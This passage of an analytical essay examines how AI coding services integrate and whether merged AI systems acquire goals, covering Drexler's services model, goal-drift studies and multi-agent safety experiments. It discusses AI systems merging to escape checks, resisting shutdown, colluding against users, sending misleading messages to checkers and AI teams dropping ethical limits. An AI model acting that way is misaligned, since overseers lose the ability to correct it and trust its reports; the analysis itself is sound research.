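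Anthropic had revoked xAI's access to Claude earlier in 2026, according to JBizNews' *Musk’s xAI Launches Grok Build, Targeting Anthropic’s Claude in AI Coding Race*. It had also cut off Windsurf, but it kept supplying Cursor after SpaceX bought it, so it does not refuse to sell to every competitor. IDC suggests that Anthropic wanted to keep its access to SpaceX's computers. Axios reports that SpaceX trained Grok 4.5 on the same computing capacity that it leases to Anthropic and Google.

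The two companies can therefore hurt each other. SpaceX might refuse to renew the lease if Anthropic stopped supplying Claude, and Anthropic might stop supplying Claude if SpaceX ended the lease. Windsurf had nothing comparable to withhold. Mutual dependence can make a contract safer without common ownership, but only for companies that have something their supplier needs.

At the end of November, SpaceX renamed Cursor to Grok Build, which was already the name of its own command-line coding tool. AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026) reports that both tools now use Cursor's harness. The command-line version also supports models from Anthropic and Google and several open-weight models. One harness can therefore control models from several owners, which is central direction. But each customer's session has its own task, so the shared software doesn't mean that one controller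 is planning everybody's work.

### Products that use several companies' models

The coding market has become more integrated in some ways and less in others. Anthropic sells Claude Code, OpenAI sells Codex and SpaceX sells Grok Build, so each owns both a model and an agent that uses it. But their models also reach customers through other companies' products. Microsoft's GitHub has a product called Agent HQ, where programmers can assign work to coding agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Cognition and xAI, according to the newsletter *Cursor introduces a new model built for agents*. As long as the programmer decides which agent does what, Agent HQ is more a shared interface than an orchestrator. It would show central direction if the software made those decisions.

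Customers seem to value having a choice of suppliers. Analysts at ABI Research expect it to remain a selling point for Cursor under SpaceX. Even Amazon, which has its own tool, Kiro, reportedly gave its employees access to Claude Code and Codex after concerns that Kiro had fallen behind, according to JBizNews. Baldwin and Clark's option reasoning predicts this preference when nobody knows which supplier will have the best model next year.

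Open-weight models provide a different kind of protection, because the developer can't switch them off at a week's notice once a company has downloaded the weights. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family, for example, includes models with between 600 million and 397 billion weights, and VentureBeat writes that the most capable models with permissive licences mostly come from Chinese developers. A company that builds on one still has to pay for computers and further training, and the developer may keep its next model private. Products built on the same open weights share that model's training, even when different companies own them.

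### Open protocols and control of the interface

Shared protocols make it easier to connect services that different companies own. The best known is the Model Context Protocol, which standardises how an AI agent connects to external tools and data. Usually, one central agent then directs services that have separate owners.

*Going Headless?* lists three kinds of relationship between an orchestrator and the companies whose services it calls. Many services connect through an open protocol on standard terms. Others have a negotiated partnership, and a few receive a share of the revenue. A negotiated contract can require notice before an interface changes or limit what the orchestrator's owner does with data, but it usually can't guarantee that the orchestrator will choose the service. *Going Headless?* gives the example of Wolfram, whose plugin OpenAI featured in ChatGPT in 2023 before dropping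 plugins altogether.

An orchestrator's owner can also influence which model people use within its own product. In a thread on Cursor's user forum, *Cursor IDE force enabling Grok 4.5 and setting as default model*, users complained that the program kept switching them to Grok. Cursor's staff replied that a promotion had suggested Grok for new chats, and that a bug had let the promotion override users' choices, even for people who had turned Grok off. They withdrew the promotion. Although the override was apparently accidental, the deliberate promotion shows how a company can favour its own model while still offering others.

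### Who answers for the result

Where one company's work stops depends on more than cost and competition. *Going Headless?* and *Redrawing the AI Map*, both published in May 2026, distinguish two boundaries. The interface boundary is where a customer asks for work and an agent sends it to the right service. The accountability boundary is where someone reviews the result, keeps the evidence and takes responsibility. AI agents can easily move the interface boundary, but moving the accountability boundary may require a change in law or professional practice.

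*Redrawing the AI Map* predicts the outcome from two properties of a task. One is verification cost, the cost of finding out whether the result is correct and defensible. The other is how easily responsibility can pass to another organisation. For the motor insurer, the predictions might look like this:

| Task | Cost of checking | Can responsibility move? | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a garage's estimate | Low | Mostly | Buy a separate service |
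| Refusing a claim for fraud | High | Hardly | Keep decision, evidence and review together |
| Handling a whole claim | Mixed | Partly | Buy the reading, keep the decision |

Price alone won't move the second boundary, because someone has to be liable for mistakes. Suppose a vendor charges the insurer 40 cents to screen a claim, and each wrongful refusal costs $20,000 in compensation and legal fees. If the vendor accepted full liability, one wrongful refusal in every 50,000 claims would use up all its fees. The vendor will therefore charge far more or leave the liability with the insurer. If the insurer is liable, it needs to know how the vendor's service reached its score, and it may prefer to make the final decision itself.

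Professional rules have a similar effect. An AI agent can draft an account reconciliation, but an audit opinion needs documented evidence and an accountant who will sign it. *Going Headless?* predicts that companies selling such judgments will let outside agents start work and check its progress, but keep control of the evidence and the signature. The boundary can shift. Courts and lawyers accepted software that helps sort documents, and American regulators allow automated investment advisers, though these still have the legal duties of human advisers.

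Moving work to a general agent can also create what the two papers call rule debt. Suppose a claims manager writes a prompt telling an agent to investigate any dented bonnet reported more than ten days after a hailstorm. The prompt is now company policy, but it may have no owner, no test and no record of changes. If the insurer changes the limit to thirty days, somebody has to find every prompt that contains the old one. Keeping such rules in a managed claims system avoids some of this work, which gives the insurer a reason not to hand the whole process to an outside orchestrator.

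Both papers offer theory and examples but no measurements. *Redrawing the AI Map* presents seven propositions and works through cases such as audit, legal services and procurement, but it doesn't estimate verification costs or test whether companies keep more work in-house when those costs are higher. The argument is plausible where the law names a responsible person, but much less certain for ordinary business services, where customers may accept weaker evidence for a lower price.

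A company that has to answer for a decision has reason to keep it out of the hands of the orchestrator's owner, and to bring the decision, the evidence and the review together under its own ownership, or at least its control. It has little reason to train those parts jointly. If the insurer trained its document reader and payment calculator to exchange numbers that nobody can interpret, it would have a harder time explaining a refusal in court.

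### Confidentiality and competition law

Many competing companies use the same AI model and don't want it to learn their secrets. *Going Headless?* notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google exclude business customers' inputs and outputs from training by default. Two insurers can then use identical weights without either one's claim files changing the model for the other. The protection is weaker for employees who use personal accounts. Outsiders also find it hard to check how much a supplier learns from which tools customers use and which answers they correct.

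Confidentiality mainly limits joint training across customers, so a developer may be unable to get the data it would need to train one system on the whole industry's results. It doesn't stop one company from owning the model that all the customers use, or each insurer from placing its own services under one orchestrator.

Competition law can block some of the same combinations. If rival insurers let one service set their premiums using their pooled private data, a court might treat the arrangement as collusion even if the insurers never spoke to one another. The US Justice Department made a similar argument in 2024 when it sued RealPage, whose software recommended rents based on confidential data from competing landlords.

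The law offers less help to a company in Windsurf's position. American and European law mostly let suppliers choose their customers. In the European Union, a dominant company may have to supply a competitor if its product is indispensable, but this is hard to show when several developers sell good models. Having those alternatives also makes a refusal less harmful.

Authorities can also review mergers, including some that don't involve buying a company. In 2024 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority decided that Microsoft's hiring of most of the staff of Inflection, an AI start-up, counted as a merger, but cleared the deal. Google's hiring of Windsurf's leaders raised a similar issue, since a company can hire the most important people and leave the business to someone else. Merger control applies to changes in ownership and control, so SpaceX would not ordinarily need a new review to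 train Grok and Composer together, because it already owns both.

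## Whether a merged system acquires a goal of its own

A company that owns its AI services, directs them through one orchestrator and trains them together has three of the four kinds of integration. The fourth, a single objective, doesn't automatically follow, and *Comments on CAIS* summarises Drexler's reasons for doubting that it will. Economists can describe any rational agent as maximising a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to outcomes the agent prefers. That description may not fit a system of rational agents, whose members can compete with or criticise one another. AI services needn't even be rational agents, so Drexler thinks a system of them is even less likely to maximise a utility function.

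### Three services that vote in a circle

Suppose the motor insurer has a small, doubtful claim and can pay it, inspect the car or refuse. Three services rank the options, and the orchestrator follows the majority.

| Service | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter writer | Pay | Inspect | Refuse |
| Fraud detector | Inspect | Refuse | Pay |
| Payment calculator | Refuse | Pay | Inspect |

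The payment calculator puts inspection last because inspecting the car would cost more than the claim. Each service's ranking makes sense, but the majority preferences form a cycle. Two services rank paying above inspecting, two rank inspecting above refusing, and two rank refusing above paying. No utility function can represent these majority preferences, because the number for paying would have to be higher than itself.

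If the orchestrator holds a vote between two options and then a vote between the winner and the third, the third always wins, so whoever chooses the order of the votes decides the claim. If the system paid a cent for each change the majority favoured, it could also go from refusing to inspecting, then to paying, then back to refusing, and end up three cents poorer.

The circular ranking comes from the voting rule as much as from the services. If each service scored every option and the orchestrator added the scores, the totals would always produce a consistent ranking. A developer could easily make that change, so the example shows that rational parts can form an irrational whole, but not that this is likely.

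### What a common objective can gain

Developers have a reason to make the whole system consistent, because parts with separate objectives can harm one another. Suppose different vendors supply the document reader and the payment calculator, and each builds its service to keep its own costs down. The reader can save 1 cent per claim by leaving its records untidy, but the calculator then spends 3 cents sorting them out. The calculator can save 1 cent per claim by returning vague error messages, which cost the reader 3 cents. The table shows the results in cents, with the reader's result first.

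| | Calculator takes care | Calculator takes the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Reader takes care | 0, 0 | −3, +1 |
| Reader takes the shortcut | +1, −3 | −2, −2 |

Each service gains 1 cent per claim by taking its shortcut, whatever the other does, so both take their shortcuts and each ends up losing 2 cents. A controller that maximised the sum would reject both shortcuts, because each gains one service 1 cent but costs the other 3. Each service would then end at 0, which would save $40,000 in total over a million claims.

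The vendors could get the same result by agreeing to give up the shortcuts. Each would gain 2 cents a claim, so the agreement is worthwhile if drafting and enforcing it costs each vendor less than that. If it costs each vendor half a cent a claim, both services would end at −0.5. As the cost of the agreement approaches zero, so does the advantage of a single controller. Cheap bargaining therefore weakens the case for a common objective in the same way that it weakens the case for a common owner.

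### Merging utility functions

The controller in this example adds the two services' results. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved that any rational group has to do something similar. Suppose that every member maximises expected utility, that the group does too, and that the group prefers whatever all its members prefer and is indifferent whenever they all are. The group's utility function must then be a weighted sum of the members' utility functions:

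*U* = *w*₁*u*₁ + *w*₂*u*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*u*ₙ.

The proof has two main steps. First, the group's utility can depend only on its members' utilities, because the group is indifferent whenever all its members are. Second, expected utility theory values a coin toss between two options at the average of their values, both for the members and for the group. The group's utility must then be a weighted sum of its members' utilities, plus a constant, because no other function of them satisfies this rule for every gamble.

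The theorem doesn't settle the weights. If the controller gives the document reader a weight of *w* and the payment calculator 1 − *w*, the reader's shortcut is worth

*w* − 3(1 − *w*) = 4*w* − 3.

Once *w* exceeds 0.75, the controller allows the reader's shortcut and forbids the calculator's. The reader then ends at +1 and the calculator at −3. The calculator had −2 without a controller, so its vendor would refuse to merge on those terms.

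Nascimento (2025), in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, shows that Harsanyi's result still holds approximately if a group occasionally overrides a unanimous preference. If the group departs from unanimity by at most 0.1 units of utility, its utility function stays within 0.05 of some weighted sum of its members' utilities. But the theorem assumes that the group has a utility function, so it doesn't apply to the three services whose votes formed a cycle, because they don't have one.

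Wei Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, argues that AI systems that could trade with each other would have good reason to merge instead. Two AI systems could build a third that maximises a weighted average of their utility functions, then transfer all their information and assets to it. They would need to check its objective only once, while building it, whereas a merged company has to keep checking that its staff serve the owners. If this works, a whole society of AI systems might voluntarily merge into one.

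Systems that can rewrite themselves might instead all adopt the combined utility function, with a trusted third party checking that they had. Wei Dai notes that this process could stop at two large groups, because no third party would remain to check them. Dai's 2019 *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* adds that systems able to merge wouldn't need laws to keep the peace among themselves. A system that lets people change it or switch it off might be unable to merge with one that doesn't, which would put it at a competitive disadvantage.

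The proposal requires each system to have a utility function that others can read and verify. Nobody knows whether current language models have one, or how to extract it if they do. The systems would also have to agree on how to weight their utility functions, so reaching a bargain would still be difficult even though merging removes the need to enforce it. If they disagreed about facts, Wei Dai's merged system would have to average their probabilities, whereas Harsanyi's theorem assumes that all members share the same ones. *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* points out that copies of one AI that all serve the same person could avoid many of these problems, because they wouldn't need explicit utility functions to share an aim.

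Merging utility functions also poorly describes what would happen to Drexler's services. A fraud detector that scores one claim and stops has no objective that depends on next year's profits, so its owner would do any bargaining. If every service's objective ends with today's claim, so does a weighted sum of those objectives. Such a merger can make a system more consistent, but it produces a lasting goal only if at least one part already had one.

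### Maximising a sum that nobody pursues

A system can also maximise something without having that as a goal. Negishi's *Welfare Economics and Existence of an Equilibrium for a Competitive Economy* (1960) proved that a competitive market maximises a weighted sum of its consumers' utilities. Each consumer's weight is inversely proportional to their marginal utility of income, the utility they would gain from one more dollar.

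Suppose two consumers have incomes of $100 and $300, and each one's utility is the logarithm of the amount they consume. An extra dollar adds about 1/100 to the first consumer's utility and 1/300 to the second's, so the weights are 0.25 and 0.75. If there are 400 units of goods to divide, the weighted sum

0.25 log *x*₁ + 0.75 log *x*₂

is highest when the first consumer gets 100 units and the second gets 300. At a price of $1 a unit, that is exactly what they will buy. Neither of them has calculated the sum or wants to increase it.

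Negishi's equilibrium, in which a market maximises a weighted sum of consumers' utilities, is a useful test of the idea that companies which coordinate closely enough would amount to a single agent. Lower transaction costs might bring an economy closer to this equilibrium, and so make it look more like something that maximises. But suppose a new tax moves $100 from a consumer with $300 to one with $100. The weights become 0.5 and 0.5, and the market settles at the maximum of a different sum. The richer consumer may lobby against the tax to protect their own income, but nobody tries to restore the old sum. An agent whose goal was to maximise the old sum would look for a way around the tax.

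Markets do adjust to smaller obstacles. If a large garage closes, repair prices rise and other garages take on more work. Predicting the market as if someone were maximising the sum can therefore be accurate for a while, but the prediction has to change whenever the distribution of income does. The theorem also assumes no increasing returns to scale, which fits AI badly because training a model is very expensive and serving one more customer is cheap.

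### When a group is an agent

In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit set a stricter standard. They count a group as an agent if it has representations of how things are, motivations that specify how things should be, and the capacity to act on both. Market prices carry information, but a market has no common motivation. A company can meet all three conditions with its accounts, its budget and managers who act on them. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List treats companies and AI systems as parallel cases, since both can be non-human agents whose goals affect society.

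A group of this kind can reach a conclusion that most of its members reject. Suppose the insurer pays a hail claim only if the policy was valid and hail caused the damage. One service answers yes to both questions. A second says the policy was valid but hail didn't cause the damage, and a third says the opposite on both points. A majority answers yes to each question, yet two of the three services would refuse the claim. If the orchestrator takes a vote on each question and then draws the conclusion itself, the system pays. List and Pettit generally favour procedures like this because they keep a group's judgements consistent.

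The insurer's claims system could meet List and Pettit's conditions for agency if it kept a record of each claim, had a target for settling it, and could reassign work to meet that target. It would then be an agent, but its task would end once the claim was settled. The conditions therefore don't distinguish Drexler's services from the systems he worries about.

*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) calls a group a collective agent, whatever its inner states, if treating it as one rational agent predicts its behaviour, including how it would respond if its circumstances changed. A termite colony is a natural candidate. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) notes that it may be unreasonable to say that a single termite has the goal of building a mound, although attributing that goal to the colony could predict much of what it does.

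A definition based on prediction could easily include too much, because anything maximises a utility function that gives every outcome the same value. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore call an agent non-trivial only if its behaviour differs between at least two sets of circumstances.

Their main example is the actor-critic design, which is common in reinforcement learning. The actor chooses actions that the critic rates highly, and the critic learns to predict the real reward. Suppose the insurer's actor chooses a garage for each repair, and the critic predicts savings of $30 at one garage and $50 at the other. The actor picks the second. If that garage raises its prices and the savings fall to $10, the critic lowers its prediction and the actor switches to the first garage.

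Neither the actor nor the critic has savings as its objective. A critic that overestimated the savings would satisfy the actor's objective, and an expensive garage with predictable prices would satisfy the critic's. Together they pursue savings and adjust when circumstances change, but only because the critic keeps learning from the real reward. If the insurer stopped training the critic, the actor would keep choosing the second garage after its prices rose. An insurer could build something similar by accident if it connected a service that proposes actions to another that predicts profits.

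### An open-ended aim for the orchestrator

The simplest way for a merged system to get a lasting goal is for its owner to give it one, such as maximising shareholder value in Ngo's example. According to *Comments on CAIS*, Drexler agrees that this would be dangerous and considers this scenario more relevant than other accounts of how advanced AI could cause harm.

Only the orchestrator would need the goal. The fraud detector could still score one claim at a time and the letter writer could write one letter at a time. The orchestrator would decide which claims to score, how high a score leads to a refusal, and what the letters should achieve. Testing these two services separately wouldn't reveal the goal, because neither has it.

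An instruction to maximise shareholder value has no natural end, unlike an instruction to settle one claim. Ngo argues that most complex tasks will be achievable by some combination of services. If so, an orchestrator with an open-ended goal could use all of those abilities to pursue it, even if each service is narrow.

Companies already give human executives vague, open-ended aims, but executives have other interests, get tired and eventually retire. An AI orchestrator might pursue such an aim more consistently. That depends on how faithfully a model follows such an instruction over a long period, which researchers have started to measure.

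### Training the whole system on long-run results

A system might also acquire a goal that nobody wrote down. If a developer connected a service that makes plans to one that carries them out, and gave both internet access, the resulting system could do a great deal. But its aim would depend on each request, and people could read a plan before the system carried it out. By contrast, the end-to-end training that Shah expects to prevail adjusts every part according to its effect on the final result.

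What the system learns then depends heavily on how long the developer waits before measuring the result. Suppose wrongly refusing a claim saves the insurer $1,000 now, but the customer leaves, which costs $300 a year in lost profit for five years. Training on monthly results teaches the system to refuse the claim. Training on five-year results teaches it to pay, because refusing loses $500 overall. The insurer has a commercial reason to use the longer period, and in this case the customer benefits too. But a longer period also rewards other actions whose benefits take time to appear, which could include making the system harder to replace.

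Training a network of services end to end pushes the whole network towards a higher score, but only in the situations that the training covers. The result may be a set of habits that worked well in those situations rather than a utility-maximising agent. For example, an insurer's system might learn to demand extra paperwork because this lowers the claims bill. If a new law then made such demands expensive, a system that pursued a lower bill would stop making them, while one that had learned a habit would continue, even though both could have had the same score in training.

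Developers can also train parts of a network in this way. If three services use the same document reader and send their errors back to it, training the reader minimises a weighted sum of those errors. This sum resembles Harsanyi's formula, but it covers only accuracy at three bounded tasks. Again, the more likely problem is that the records become harder for people to read.

### How well language models pursue the goals they get

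Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured how fully a model uses its abilities to achieve a goal it has been given. Let *R* be the model's average result, *R*₀ the average from choosing at random, and *R*\* the result it would get by fully using its abilities. Its goal-directedness is

(*R* − *R*₀)/(*R*\* − *R*₀).

In one task, the model took imprecise measurements of several blocks and then had to build the tallest possible tower from two of them. If random choices give an average height of 15 centimetres and the model's measuring skill would allow 18, a tower of 17 scores two-thirds. Because the formula adjusts for ability, a model that measures badly can still score 1 by building as tall a tower as its measuring skill allows.

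Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, with 30 runs of each task. Most fell short of full goal-directedness. All of them took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger job than when it was the whole job, which favours bounded services in one respect. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built a poor tower anyway. Encouraging a model to "really go for it" helped only somewhat.

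An orchestrator also has to keep to its goal when other people want something else. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, put models in charge of a simulated investment fund with the goal of either maximising profits or minimising carbon emissions. News articles and emails from staff and investors then pushed for the opposite goal. The drift score is the drop, under this pressure, in the share of the budget that a model put into investments that suited its goal, so a fall from 80% to 60% scores 0.2.

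When the instructions simply stated the goal, models told to maximise profits had drift scores between 0.51 and 0.93, and models told to minimise emissions scored between 0.25 and 0.37. Telling models to pursue only the assigned goal reduced drift significantly. In the hardest version of the test, the best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens.

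Newer models drifted much less in the same simulation. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) gave models the goal of maximising profits and more explicit instructions. All the models they tested except the older GPT-4o mini showed almost no drift over 30 simulated quarters. This makes Ngo's scenario more plausible than the earlier results did, because maximising a fund's profits is close to maximising shareholder value. But the simulation offered only a few kinds of action, and it didn't test whether a model would resist being replaced.

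The newer models were less reliable when they took over from another agent. Menon and colleagues let GPT-4o mini drift for 30 quarters and then gave its record to a newer model for the next ten. Several models that had kept to the goal when working alone continued the drift, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to maximising profits. In a merged system, an aim could therefore spread from one agent to another through a shared record without anyone assigning it.

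A model's record of its own past actions can have the same effect. When researchers changed the goal from profits to emissions after 15 quarters, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profits. The version of Claude that reasons before acting usually switched. The models that kept pursuing profits may simply have been continuing the pattern in their record, even though their behavior looks like commitment to the original goal.

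### Goals, habits and random errors

A goal is hard to tell from a habit by watching behaviour alone. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested the open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B in a simple maze. When the model needed a key to unlock a door, it reached its destination every time. When the researchers removed the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves went towards the key.

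Arghal and colleagues also examined the model's internal activity and found a rough map of its position and the destination. The model's moves mostly fitted this map. Its behaviour therefore seems to combine a real plan with an attraction to anything that looks like a goal, at least in a small maze that it can see all at once. An observer who saw only the first maze might miss this attraction and conclude that the model collected keys purely as a means to an end.

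Failures can also follow no goal at all. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, divide a model's errors into bias, which is the same each time, and variance, which differs between attempts:

error = bias² + variance.

Suppose the correct payment on a claim is $1,000. A system that always pays $900 has only bias, while one that pays $900 half the time and $1,100 the other half has only variance. If a system consistently pursues the wrong goal, its errors should be mainly bias.

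Hägele and colleagues tested models including Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini on science questions, software repairs and questions about safety. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their errors that came from variance. Larger models were more consistent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones their errors were no more consistent, and sometimes less. The researchers therefore expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than like steady pursuit of the wrong goal. However, they measured only the share of errors that came from variance, so a powerful system that made few errors could still do serious damage through the consistent ones.

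### What changes when several agents work together

Most of these experiments tested one agent at a time. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) tested groups, mainly of ten GPT-4.1 agents. Each agent chose a number, and the group succeeded if the numbers added up to a hidden target. The agents couldn't communicate, didn't know how many others there were, and learned only whether the total was too high or too low. If the target is 60 and all ten agents choose 5, the total is too low. If they all then choose 7, it is too high. To succeed reliably, the agents have to respond differently from one another.

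Riedl measured whether data on the whole group predicted its next result better than data on the separate agents did. Agents with only the basic instructions influenced one another's results but didn't coordinate well. Giving each agent a different personality produced stable differences between them, but these helped the group reach the target only when Riedl also told the agents to think about what the others might do. The group then behaved like an integrated unit with a goal, although it had no orchestrator and no joint training for the task. However, the goal came from Riedl's instructions, and the game ended once the group reached the target.

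Combining agents can also make their behaviour more consistent. Hägele and colleagues found that combining several attempts reduced the share of errors due to variance. Suppose one system's error consists of 2 units of squared bias and 8 of variance. Averaging four independent attempts cuts the variance to 2 and leaves the bias unchanged, so the total error falls from 10 to 4 and the share due to variance falls from 80% to 50%. If four copies of a model share a slight tendency to refuse valid claims, combining them will make the insurer's decisions more accurate overall, but the remaining errors will be more consistently unfair to customers.

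## What integration does to the safety argument for services

Merged services could be dangerous even without a lasting goal, because the absence of such a goal is only one of the reasons to think that services are safe. Drexler's argument has five premises:

- Each task is bounded.
- People can read the traffic between services.
- Services can check one another independently.
- No goal governs the whole.
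- Humans keep the strategic decisions.

### What the premises claim

A service with a bounded task has no reason to seek power, and Drexler adds that optimisation tends to make services narrower, because developers who want to save computation will tend to remove abilities that a task doesn't need. He inferred in 2019 that an efficient translation system would never plan a vehicle's route. Language models can now translate and plan routes, so a service's instructions, permissions and budget now limit it more than its abilities do.

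People can limit what an opaque service knows if they can read the traffic between services. A letter writer that has never received a customer's medical records can't reveal them, although it might guess some of what they contain. But this works only if the insurer can see what the other services send the letter writer.

Drexler relies on independent checking to answer the worry that advanced AI systems would collude against their users. Collusion is easiest among a few similar systems that interact repeatedly and can see one another's actions, and much harder among many different systems if a single honest critic can expose the plan. Developers have ordinary reasons to prefer variety, since different models produce different solutions and detect different faults.

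Using several critics helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes. Suppose each of three critics misses 10% of bad plans. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss about 1 bad plan in 1,000 (0.1³). But if half of each critic's misses come from a shared blind spot, all three miss about 50 in 1,000.

Drexler qualifies the premise that no goal governs the whole system. He warns that connected services might develop agent-like behaviour that nobody intended, and he sees "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents.

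Drexler expects competition to push people to give AI the tactical decisions that depend on speed, such as guiding missiles or trading shares. He argues that people can still control strategy, because a system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, and a leader in a hurry can choose from a short list by instinct. People can also take their time choosing a strategy that includes fast responses, as American nuclear plans do.

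Wei Dai doubts that narrow services could give people good enough advice. There is little past data for predicting how disruptive a new technology will be, so a narrow service could miss the technology's most important effects. A general reasoner might notice them, but it could also replace many of the services. People may also lose control of routine decisions before strategic ones. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) predicts that some institutions will end up with only agents where agents are faster or cheaper than people.

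### How each kind of integration affects the premises

The table considers each kind of integration without the other three.

| Premise | Common ownership | Central direction | Joint training | Single objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each task is bounded | Stands | Weaker for the orchestrator | Weaker | Depends on the goal |
| People can read the traffic | Stands | Stands | At risk | Weaker |
| Services check one another independently | Slightly weaker | Weaker | At risk | At risk |
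| No goal governs the whole | Stands | At risk if the aim is open-ended | Weaker | Fails |
| Humans keep the strategic decisions | Stands | At risk if the aim is open-ended | Mostly stands | At risk if the goal is open-ended |

Suppose one company buys all four of the motor insurer's claims services and changes nothing else. The document reader still reads one claim and stops, and the services exchange the same records as before. They have no common goal, and managers still decide which risks to insure. Checking becomes slightly less reliable, because a company that owns both the payment calculator and the service that audits it may lose money when the audit finds a fault. Common ownership also puts fewer people in control of the services, which is dangerous if those people want to misuse them. Most of the other dangers depend on what the owner does next.

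Adding an orchestrator doesn't change the other services' tasks, but the orchestrator's own task is wider. If it handles one claim at a time, its task is still bounded, whereas running the claims department all year is much closer to an open-ended job. The services' messages may become easier to read, because they all pass through one point where the insurer can keep a copy. Checks on the orchestrator's plans become weaker, because the orchestrator decides which checker to use, what to show it and whether to act on its answer. If the checker reports only to the orchestrator, it can't expose a bad plan, even if its answer is correct.

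Whether central direction threatens the last two premises depends on the orchestrator's instructions. If it is told to settle one claim, the system has no lasting goal and managers still decide strategy. If it is told to maximise shareholder value, every service it uses helps to pursue that goal, and the orchestrator has to make strategic choices, such as which customers to drop, because the instruction doesn't specify them.

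Joint training most weakens people's ability to read what services send each other and the services' ability to check each other's work. Services trained together on a final result may come to exchange records that people can't read. This could become common, since Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) predicts that developers will train agents to cooperate and rely less on elaborate prompts. Services with the same weights are also likely to share blind spots, like the three critics. And if an auditor's objections lower the whole system's score, training will teach the auditor to object less.

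The other effects of joint training are less certain. Each task becomes less bounded because a service learns from results beyond its own job. The whole system may acquire a goal, or only a set of habits. Managers keep their authority but may find it harder to understand the decisions they review.

If an integrated system has a single objective, that goal governs the whole system by definition, but the danger depends on whether the goal is open-ended. A system that aims only to settle today's claim correctly still has a bounded task. With an open-ended goal, the system would have a reason to keep strategic decisions away from people who might change the goal. Its messages might still be in plain English, but it could benefit from making them misleading, and a checker with the same goal would have no reason to report the deception.

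### Divided work and diffused responsibility

Separate services aren't automatically safe, because a narrow task that stops a service from pursuing a goal of its own can also stop it from dealing with harm outside the task. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, compared teams of AI agents with single agents on 12 tasks in a simulated consultancy and a simulated software company. The teams were better at achieving business goals but worse at following ethical rules. Agents working on one part of a problem dropped ethical limits that applied to the whole problem, and well-behaved agents failed to correct the others.

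*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) looked for the cause. In its two software experiments, either one agent wrote a program alone or a project manager divided the job among eight coders. All nine agents in a team ran the same Claude model, and in the basic version the coders couldn't message one another.

One program had to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The agents' instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 or less, which was impossible. Of the 100 patients in the test, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% of them meant treating at least 27 people. The average cost would then be at least

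(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500)/100 = $1,445.

An average of $1,000 pays for treating only 14 patients. The agents therefore had to choose between saving lives and saving money.

The teams' programs caught far fewer cases than the single agents' programs with three of the five models. The gap was about 59 percentage points with Mythos Preview (the most capable of the five), 36 with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6. It was about 5 points with Opus 4.1 and 1 point with Sonnet 4.6.

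The other program recommended news articles, and the agents had to balance the number of views against the amount of misinformation. This time Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A company therefore can't rely on tests of a single agent to predict how a team will behave, or on a team's behaviour in one job to predict its behaviour in another. In a third set of tests, on writing consulting proposals, Opus 4.1 had a clear gap, but the newer models had a smaller one or none.

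To find out why the teams did worse, Srinivasan and colleagues had an AI model read the agents' transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the finished sepsis program, noticed that it would harm patients, and tried to fix it. Across all five models, single agents' programs caught 24 percentage points more cases than the teams' programs. Adjusting for these three behaviours reduced the difference to 4 points. This suggests that most of the gap came from diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. The same behaviours explained the news results less well and had a consistent effect only for Opus 4.7.

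Having agents check one another's work didn't reliably help. The researchers tried separate reviewers, coders who reviewed one another, and reviews by the manager, and they tried telling reviewers to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy was to make one coder responsible for the safety of the whole program, with permission to change any part of it, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing the work. This mostly brought the teams back to the single agents' level, although an 8-point gap remained for Opus 4.6 on the news task.

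These results weaken Drexler's premise about checking but don't refute it. The reviewers ran the same model as the coders, whereas Drexler recommends critics with different training and roles. Each team also had one manager and effectively one owner, so the experiments tested dividing up a job more than keeping companies' services apart. An insurer could use the same remedy without merging its services, by making one person or service responsible for whether the customer gets a fair decision and letting them reopen any stage of the claim.

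### One agent for each user

Agents that serve different people are more like separately owned services. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested 77 situations in which several users had to share something scarce, with either one agent for all the users or a separate agent for each. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 5 when the separate agents could communicate. The first two rows show how much of the best possible value the agents achieved, and the third shows how often they booked an urgent patient in time and found a new appointment for the patient they displaced.

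| What the users shared | One agent for all | One agent each |
|---|---|---|
| A computing budget | 64% | 30% |
| A queue for software changes | 92% | 81% |
| A clinic's calendar | 84.3% | 70.5% |

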